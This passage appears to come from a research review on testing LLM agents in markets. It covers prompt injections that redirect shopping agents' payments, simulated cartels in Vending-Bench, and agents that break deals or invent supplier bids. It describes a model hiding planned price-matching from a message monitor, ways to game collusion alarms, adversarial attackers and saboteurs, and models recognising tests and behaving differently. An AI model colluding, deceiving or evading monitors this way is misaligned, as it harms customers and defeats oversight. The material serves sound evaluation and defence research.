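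The researchers then gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others contained prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the agent, such as an order to always choose this restaurant. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were badly affected, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no effect from any tactic.

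The journalists talked the same model, Sonnet 4.5, into giving everything away. The two versions and their tasks differed, so the comparison is imperfect. But the dishonest businesses in the simulation used fixed texts, while the journalists could read each reply and try something else. A model's resistance to prepared tricks may therefore reveal little about how well it will resist a persistent person.

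Businesses could also win customers without lying, by answering first. In a separate test of offer order, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely the third, which usually gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions.

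Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from fast replies than from better products. This depends on how much worse the first offer can be before agents wait for another, which can't be determined from the acceptance rates alone. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent accepts the first. But even a moderate preference for speed would encourage businesses to race to reply first, as blockchain traders already race for a place in the block.

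Longer search results also hurt customers. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The experiments did not include fake listings, but someone could presumably use many false identities to fill the results and make good businesses harder to find.

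These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well search more carefully. The test would be easy to repeat because the researchers have published the software.

### Knowing the other side's limits

A buyer's agent may know that its user would pay up to $1,000 for an item and hopes to pay $500. It needs the $1,000 limit to decide when to walk away, but a seller who learned that limit could ask for $999. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured what happens when agents learn such limits. They tested ten recent models in simulated markets, with no people or real money, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

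The largest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading one unit. Everyone submits one price simultaneously. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid is at least as high as its asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose a buyer values the item at 100 and a seller can supply it for 40. If they know little about each other, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask 60, so they trade at 70 and gain 30 each. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask 90, so they don't trade and the whole gain of 60 is lost.

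Erdogan and colleagues compared agents that knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost with agents that knew the exact values and costs. With full disclosure, the share of possible gains from trade that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' and sellers' prices were too far apart. When the researchers mixed two models in the same auction, all six combinations they tried did worse with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

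Agents sometimes do better with more information. In a different game, two agents swapped quantities of two goods and could exchange up to eight messages. Full disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% of the maximum to 85.6% and lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models, because so many swaps are possible, and made almost no difference to the other.

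Disclosure can also increase the number of deals while making them less equal. In a third game, a buyer and a seller negotiated a single price. If *s* is the seller's share of the gain, the researchers' score for a deal is

$$4s(1-s)$$

Deals are scored on how evenly they split the gain. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. With a limit of four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but its average score per deal fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they answered it. Longer conversations led to more equal deals for most models, but not for Grok 4.7.

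Most tests of the cooperation methods described earlier give every agent the full payoff table. Realistic tests have to hide some of the payoffs, which could help or hurt depending on the model and the market. An outsider who tricks an agent into revealing its user's limit can also profit from it without breaking the auction's rules.

A mediator could receive the exact figures and keep them from the other side. In a version of the swapping game where a mediator proposed the best overall exchange, full information led to nearly perfect outcomes. That mediator was designed to be honest, but a dishonest one could sell both sides' limits.

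### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

All of these trials treated a deal between two agents as a good outcome if both gained. But agents may also agree on something that harms a third party. For example, two shops that sell the same product are in a social dilemma in which defecting means undercutting the other's price. If both cooperate, they form a price-fixing cartel, which is illegal in most countries because it makes customers pay higher prices.

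The mechanisms that sustain cooperation can also sustain a cartel. Repeated play lets a seller punish a rival that cuts its price, and a contract could fine the rival. CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma is an example, because contracts score well by getting both sellers to name high prices. Those prices hurt nobody because the game has no customers, but if customers had to pay them, the same score would measure how well the sellers had colluded.

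Sellers don't need to exchange messages to do this. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in a simulated market, where simple learning programs arrived at prices above the competitive level. The best-known evidence from a real market is a working paper from the same year by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu on German petrol stations. These stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017.

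Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for stations where several aspects of pricing changed abruptly at about the same time, such as how often the station changed its price and how fast it responded to a rival. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption across the rest of each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

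Adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average at stations with a competitor nearby and had no such effect at stations without one. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. If the software only predicted demand better, a station should benefit whether or not it has rivals and whatever software they use. The increase also took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. This evidence comes from a real market, but adoption was inferred from the prices, and the pricing programs were not LLM agents.

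For LLM agents, most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. The money and customers are simulated, but the agents can harm each other. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

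Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms in a run from the summer of 2026. According to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, all three paid $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately dropped its price to $2.14. If all customers buy from the cheapest machine, this almost triples Sol's profit, because it gives up one cent of its 65-cent margin and sells to every customer instead of a third of them. Breaking the agreement would count as a failure in a test of cooperation, but it saved customers only a cent a bottle, unless the other sellers responded by cutting their prices further.

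Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

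A market that rewards profit may favour the models that collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8 and fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models, but the model also earned less. It did worse on a separate benchmark too, so honesty may not explain its lower earnings. Opus 5 later set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, and it invented supplier bids during the test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

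A program that reads the agents' messages could easily flag some of this collusion. In the transcripts of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, for example, a seller wrote, "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65. Avoid undercutting." But in one case that NeuronFeed describes, Fable 5 refused an invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so it would have looked like the honest agent to a program that read only its messages.

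### Counting the customers

Measuring the harm requires a score that includes people outside the agreement. Let *P* be the participants, *O* everyone else affected, and *u* each party's payoff when the participants take actions *a*. Total welfare is

$$W(a) = \sum_{i \in P} u_i(a) + \sum_{j \in O} u_j(a)$$

The harm to outsiders is how much less they get than they would if the participants competed, which leads to the outcome *a*⁰:

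$$H(a) = \sum_{j \in O} \left[u_j(a^0) - u_j(a)\right]$$

Tests of cooperation normally report only the first sum in *W*. A cartel raises that sum, which is why it looks like a success.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that can show how the measures differ. The game repeats a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models ran two firms that sold the same two goods and could not send each other messages. Economists call this a Cournot market: firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. If the firms together produce *Q* units of a good, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. In the original experiment, one firm's costs were 40 a unit for the first good and 50 for the second, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

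The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each produces only the good it makes more cheaply. Consumers' payoff is their surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, or ½(100 − price) × *Q*. The figures below are calculated from these costs and prices for one good in one round. The last column shows the level of collusion on the study's scale, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

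| Output of the low-cost and high-cost firm | Price | Firms' profit | Consumers' surplus | Total welfare | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,344 | 2,789 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (divided market) | 70.00 | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 (equal cuts) | 70.00 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 3,244 | 4 |

Dividing the market raises the firms' profit by 25%, and consumers lose 444, a third of their surplus. Total welfare falls by only 3%, because the firm with lower costs makes every unit, and the savings offset most of the harm. A test should report *H* separately, because total welfare alone doesn't show the large transfer from consumers to firms.

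In a real market, nobody knows exactly what customers would have been willing to pay, but a tester can still estimate the harm by multiplying the price increase by the number of units sold. In the divided market, this gives 6.67 × 60 = 400. The estimate is slightly too low because it leaves out the 44 that customers lose on units they no longer buy. It is harder to find out what the price would have been under competition. A tester can calculate that price in a simulation, but Assad and colleagues had to estimate it by comparing stations.

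### Penalties for collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this market to compare a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. The enforced version relied on a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the evidence that moves it from one to another:

1. After each round, an ordinary program checks the firms' output for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a good or both firms changing their output in step.
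2. A firm that triggers the alarm gets a warning. If the pattern continues, it loses 35% of its profit for the round, then 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum fine of $200.
3. The program can suspend a persistent offender from the market for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A firm that returns to competitive output can earn credits that reduce its fines.
5. Before each round, both firms read a notice of their current status and the penalties they face.

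Dividing the market earns each firm 356 more per round than competing, and the first fine would take 35% of 1,800, or 630. Under the earlier deterrence condition, collusion is therefore unprofitable if the program imposes that fine in more than 57% of rounds. At the highest fine rate, imposing the fine in 20% of rounds is enough.

The researchers ran 90 simulations of each version with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. Without any rules, 50% of runs reached the severe tier. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44.4%, and for pairs of GPT-5 Mini the average tier rose. With enforcement, the rate was 5.6%. Using models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion, so a marketplace can't count on its sellers using different models to keep prices low.

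The evidence that the written ban failed is convincing, and it fits the earlier evidence that instructions are a weak basis for cooperation. The success of enforcement is harder to interpret, because the collusion tier depends only on how concentrated each good's output is and how far each firm specialises, not on prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in the original experiment often settled on producing about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. As the last row of the table shows, that counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

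The published profits suggest that something similar happened in the new runs. Without rules, the two firms earned 79,829 on average per run, about what they would earn in 28 rounds of the Nash equilibrium. The original game had 50 rounds. If the new runs were close to that long, the firms accused of colluding earned much less than they would have by competing, and customers may have suffered little harm.

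The opposite error, missing real collusion, is more dangerous. If both firms cut their output to 30 units of each good, customers pay 70, as they do in the divided market, and each firm earns more than it would by competing, yet the collusion tier is 0. The program that issues the fines also looks for firms whose output stays nearly identical for several rounds, so it might catch this version, but the firms could vary their shares slightly to avoid the alarm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and list this for later testing. Adding the price to both the alarm and the final score would make this trick much harder.

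## Testing against unfamiliar partners and trained attackers

Fines reduced severe collusion in the simulated Cournot market, but nobody had trained the firms there to get around the alarm. Much of the evidence on cooperation techniques has the same weakness, because the experimenters did not look for partners that would make the technique fail. Testers can push harder by changing the partners:

| Partners in the test | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
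|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Failure to cooperate even with an identical agent | Habits that work only with copies |
| Other known models | Clashes between models in use today | Strategies that none of these models plays |
| Held-out partners, which the agent never met in development | Tuning to the partners used in development | Attacks, unless the held-out group includes attackers |
| Fixed defectors | Cooperation with agents that never return it | Partners that adapt to the agent |
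| Attackers trained against the agent | Weaknesses that the attacker finds | Weaknesses that the attacker doesn't find |

Testing agents with copies of themselves can badly overstate how well they cooperate with others. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one kitchen, agents that had practised with copies of themselves often settled on a single way of working. Two groups of these agents, whose training differed only in how strongly it encouraged random exploration, could not work together at all. Pairing known models with each other, as CoopEval does, can catch such failures, but only among the models that the testers include.

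Partners that always defect are easy to program, and they expose agents that cooperate unconditionally. But an agent could pass this test just by using the safeguard described earlier, permanent defection after low payoffs, which would not stop extortion.

### Held-out partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents with partners they did not meet in training, just as researchers normally test an image classifier on pictures it did not see in training. Each test combines a game with a background population, a set of agents that the researchers trained in advance. The tested agents can practise the game beforehand, but not with the background agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this separation, so a low score should reflect trouble with unfamiliar partners rather than unfamiliar rules.

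The share of strangers also matters. A maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has a visitor mode, in which background agents outnumber the tested agents, and a resident mode, in which the tested agents are the majority. Visitors often have to pick up local customs, while residents have to keep cooperating with each other when a few strangers join. Another test fills every position with copies of one agent. An agent that has learned only half of a job does badly, because no copy does the other half.

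The first release had 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, and in most games they also trained prosocial versions that shared their rewards. In two coordination games, including Stag Hunt, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, a weakness that training scores alone would not have revealed. Prosocial agents did worse overall, but they were the only ones that learned to do significantly better than random in the river-cleaning game.

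### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, extended this kind of test to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, so the teams competed only on the surrounding program that handled memory, prompts and calculations.

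The agents acted through ordinary language in five settings. Friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 withheld scenarios, some with uncooperative partners.

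The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

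The ranking also depended heavily on the partners. In the final, the five best agents and the baseline played each other, and the previous leader came last of the six by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Three voting methods for combining the same results placed it fourth. The winner of the final had previously been fourth, only 24 Elo points behind the leader, which on the usual scale gives the leader a 53% chance of beating it. This time the winner was 128 points ahead of the former leader, which corresponds to a 68% chance. A company that bought the agent at the top of the first table might therefore have got worse results than expected once competitors bought the others.

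Some teams designed their agents around the structure of the test. In resident mode, most players are copies of the submitted agent, so one team had its agent detect copies and cooperate with them. Another team's agent changed its strategy based on a guess about whether it was in resident or visitor mode. These agents ranked only 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, but a better version of either trick could raise an agent's score without making it safer with strangers.

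The low average is weak evidence about current models, since a nine-billion-parameter model from 2024 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The gap between public and held-out scores is more informative. Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The held-out scenarios used the same five settings with a different time, place or number of players, so an unfamiliar kind of dilemma could lower scores further.

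### Training an attacker

The choice of held-out partners still depends on what the designers think partners might do. A tester can search more widely by training an attacker against the frozen agent, the method described earlier for estimating exploitability. The attacker may miss the best strategy, so its gain is only a lower bound on exploitability. A gain too large to be sampling error proves that a weakness exists, but an agent may still have weaknesses if the attacker gains nothing.

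Trained attackers can miss strategies that would score higher. Leibo and colleagues trained an "exploiter" directly on each test scenario to estimate the highest achievable score, but in some games, agents that had never seen the scenario scored higher than the exploiter. Some background agents were such strong opponents that the exploiter had trouble learning to beat them. In other games, the exploiters failed because each pursued its own reward when the group needed to cooperate.

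Both weak and strong attackers can fail to find a successful attack, so a test report should state how much computing power the attacker had, what it could see of its target and how many attempts it made. A tester could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the agent and check whether the attacker finds it.

### What attacks on Go programs showed

The clearest evidence that strong average performance does not guarantee safety comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attackers could see how KataGo would respond to any position, as anyone with a copy can, but could not read its internal parameters.

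The first attacker was trained with only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo without search, that is, without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, using less than 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. It lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the time.

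These attackers lose to amateurs, so they beat KataGo only by exploiting its particular mistakes. Human experts can also learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
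- The researchers alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 81% of games to a new one that had used less than 5% of its compute. More search made this defender harder to beat.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that program too.

The first defence would have scored perfectly against the original attack, so each repair needs to be tested against a newly trained attacker. Even after nine rounds of attack and repair, weaknesses of the same kind remained.

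Tseng and colleagues point out that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, and the program has played against an opponent throughout its training. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language has to cope with far more possible inputs. But a trading agent, unlike a Go program, can walk away from a suspicious partner or limit the size of each deal. A marketplace could also make it slow and expensive to practise against its agents, though this is hard when attackers can download the same model.

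### When the attacker sabotages the game

An attacker in Go that lowers its opponent's score also raises its own. In a cooperative game, the same goal can produce an attacker that just doesn't do its part. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. Both get 1 point if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't, but both lose 1 if either blocks the corridor. An attacker rewarded for lowering its partner's score will always block. No strategy helps against this, so the test can't distinguish a good robot from a bad one, and a robot that trains against the attacker learns nothing.

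Lauffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring the attacker to be rational, meaning that its strategy must be the best reply to at least one strategy that a partner could play. If *O*ᵢ is the attacker's goal, such as a low score for the tested agent, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \in BR(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

where π stands for the agents' strategies and *BR* for the set of best replies. Blocking the corridor is never a best reply, so this rules it out. If the tested robot always keeps left, the worst rational partner keeps right, as it would with a partner that did the same. The tested robot can learn from this. By choosing each side half the time it gets 0.5 on average, whichever side its partner takes.

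It is hard to impose this condition directly on a neural network. The method that Lauffer and colleagues call Rational Policy Gradient does it indirectly:

1. The attacker plays a separate copy of the game with a helper, called a manipulator. It learns mainly to maximise its own reward there, so it learns a sensible way to play with some partner.
2. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer the attacker towards a strategy that will work badly with the tested agent.
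3. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the tested agent.

In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an attacker trained this way. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the attacker went anticlockwise. This finding is useful because an ordinary new partner might also go anticlockwise. In the same kitchen, agents trained with an older method blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish any dishes.

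The new method also helped to train better partners. Its main version for this purpose trains two agents to work well with their own copies and badly with each other, as long as both remain rational. In the same kitchen, these agents scored 240 both with copies and with each other, which suggests that rational cooks have little reason to clash there. Agents trained with the older method also scored 240 with copies, but only 1.25 with each other.

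Results still depend on which attacker the tester trains. In a game where two agents collect coins and earn rewards for matching colours, an agent that had practised with copies of itself scored 0.98 in training. It scored 0.96 against one rational attacker but 0.16 against a second, which searched for partners that a different agent could work with. Every agent scored 0 against an attacker that didn't have to be rational.

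The condition also excludes some real attackers. An outsider could pay a participant to block the corridor, and a competitor might accept a loss to damage a marketplace. Lauffer and colleagues' method is therefore better suited to finding partners that an agent should be able to handle than to measuring the damage a saboteur could do. Their experiments used small games and small networks, so it's unclear how well the method would work with large language models.

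### A marketplace under attack

Testing with a saboteur is more meaningful in a market with many traders, because honest agents can avoid the saboteur and trade with each other. Ng and Shen tested cooperation mechanisms this way in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Their simulated market had 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods, losing 1 for every unit it made and gaining 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore had a net gain of 4.

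Agents could trade only with a fixed set of seven to nine neighbours, unless the mechanism let them change that set. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Stored goods spoiled at 20% a round, so agents had to keep trading. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own utility and said it had no obligation to cooperate.

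Each of the eight conditions ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four programmed defectors at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, when defectors made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average utility of the original agents, which the researchers call honest:

| Condition | Added rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
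| Network rewiring | Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends suspicious agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
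| Judicial | A victim pays 1 to file a complaint, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than no mechanism at all. Contracts, which had the best average in CoopEval, led to only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due. In CoopEval, a contract took effect automatically once everyone signed, while here agents had to negotiate one for each deal and could still refuse to deliver. The penalty of 6 may also have been too small for large deals, where an agent could keep several units.

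Mediation was the only mechanism under which earnings rose after every group of defectors arrived. But it spread the gains less evenly than governance did, with a Gini index of 0.221 compared with 0.068 (0 means everyone earns the same).

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on the same language model. They revised the saboteurs' instructions five times, using what they had learned from earlier attempts:

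| Attack | General approach | Honest agents' total | Change from programmed defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Simple instructions to sabotage | 1,773 | +14% |
| Version 2 | Generic false claims | 1,489 | −4% |
| Version 3 | False claims tied to real trades | 1,452 | −7% |
| Version 4 | Targeting well-connected traders | 1,519 | −2% |
| Version 5 | Spreading distrust between trading partners | 1,519 | −2% |
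| Version 6 | Accusations that nobody could check, plus offers meant to waste resources | 1,350 | −13% |

Version 6 seems to have worked partly by making honest agents suspicious of each other. In the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. But honest agents still earned more than they lost, and Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust because it can be "bent but not broken".

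### Does the result show robustness?

Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if honest agents' total utility stays positive under the strongest optimised attack, relative to a market without the mechanism under the same attack. Staying positive is too easy a test, since honest agents passed it in all eight conditions against programmed defectors. With communication alone, they earned about 6.4 a round before the defectors arrived and still earned 5.7 when nearly half of the traders always defected. Even this market had some protection, because agents kept their names, remembered how each partner had behaved and could warn one another.

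A comparison with a market without a mediator under the same attack would be more informative, but Ng and Shen report the optimised attacks only for mediation. The mediated market's total of 1,350 under version 6 is higher than the 1,209 under communication alone, but the market with communication alone faced only programmed defectors. False accusations might do more harm in that market because agents have no mediator to fall back on, or less because version 6 was developed through repeated attempts to damage a mediated market.

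About half of mediation's advantage may also be unrelated to attacks. Mediation was already 41 ahead of communication alone in the 50 rounds before any defector arrived. At that rate, its lead would have grown to 164 over the whole run, compared with an actual final lead of 347.

Chance is an even bigger problem, because Ng and Shen ran each condition and each attack only once. Version 6 lowered honest agents' total by 206, but version 1 raised it by 217. The researchers suggest that version 1's saboteurs accidentally made trading easier, but the rise could also be noise. The six totals average 1,517, with a standard deviation of about 140. If all six attacks were equally effective and the totals differed only through normally distributed noise, the lowest would average about 1,339, very close to version 6's 1,350. The drop in trade between honest agents suggests that version 6 did have an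 effect, but that figure also comes from one run per attack. Ng and Shen acknowledge that the study needs repeating.

The saboteurs were also weaker than they could have been. The simulation forced them to defect in every trade, so they couldn't build a good record and then cheat on a large order. They also couldn't return under new names after other agents had identified them. Their instructions told them to vote for mediator rules that would leave honest agents unprotected, but agents chose those rules at the start of the session, 50 rounds before the saboteurs arrived.

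Nobody attacked the mediator itself. The simulation ran it as a neutral program that charged no fee and always followed its rules, so the results don't apply to mediators with their own interests. Honest agents also received instructions calling delegation their strongest tool against defection, which would be dangerous advice if the mediator were dishonest.

### The missing comparison

A better experiment would optimise an attack separately against each condition, with the same number of revisions and the same computing budget. Let *U*(*m*, *a*) be honest agents' average total under mechanism *m* and attack *a*, let *a*\*ₘ be the strongest attack found against that mechanism, and let 0 stand for communication alone. The benefit of the mechanism under attack is

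$$B(m) = U(m, a^*_m) - U(0, a^*_0)$$

Ng and Shen have one noisy estimate of the first term for mediation and none of the second. Mediation would pass if *B* were clearly above zero. Testers should also run the same attack on both markets, as Ng and Shen's definition requires. However, an attack designed for one market may reveal little about what a determined attacker could do in the other.

Both markets also need runs without attackers. These would show how much of mediation's lead comes from ordinary trading, and whether its earnings rise because it resists defectors or only because agents get better at trading.

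The difference between mediation's 1,350 and communication's 1,209 is 141. If the standard deviation between runs is about 140, 16 runs per condition would detect a true difference of that size about four times in five. Testing two markets under three conditions (no attackers, programmed defectors and optimised attackers) would then take 96 runs, compared with the 14 that Ng and Shen report. The true variation might be smaller, because the figure of 140 includes any real differences between the six attacks. Testers should use one set of runs to choose the strongest attack and a separate set to measure its effect. Otherwise they may mistake a chance result for a strong attack.

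The attackers should be present when agents choose the mediator's rules, and they should be able to trade honestly until cheating benefits them and return under new names. Network rewiring and governance should be tested the same way, since they came second and third in the first phase and might lose less under a strong attack.

Separate runs should let attackers bribe the mediator's operator or take control of the mediator. The mediator could then cancel selected trades, reveal who is short of a good or favour whoever pays most. If honest agents earn less in those runs than in runs with communication but no mediator, a marketplace that can't verify its mediator would do better without one.

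## Tests with realistic settings and real stakes

Agents may behave differently with real customers than they do in a simulated marketplace, even one with well-trained attackers. Cecilia Elena Tilli gives four reasons they might in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*.

Most simulated games are very simple. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions and sees every payoff, while an agent that buys office supplies has to decide whom to ask, what to reveal and when to walk away. More realistic games make it harder to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate because it was unwilling or because it reasoned poorly.

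Language models also react to changes in wording that leave the payoffs unchanged, and their training data probably includes discussions of the classic games. Neutral action labels like CoopEval's don't fully solve this, because a model could still recognise the payoff table.

Models may also lack the strategic skill to cheat. An agent that hasn't noticed it could gain by cheating cooperates just like one that has noticed and declines, but the first may stop cooperating after an upgrade. A tester can check for this by asking the agent, in a separate run, to find the most profitable move. If it can't, its cooperation doesn't show that it would still cooperate if it knew how to gain by cheating.

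Tilli's last reason is that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour.

### Models that recognise tests

Evidence that AI models can tell when they are being tested has grown quickly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the problem, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises the company's findings. Each new generation of models detects tests more easily, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even when testers build a simulation from real conversations, inconsistent replies from the simulated tools can reveal the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

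Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real cases from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

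The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more. When they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they succeeded in 61% of attempts. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded in only 23%, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tried telling the models only that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

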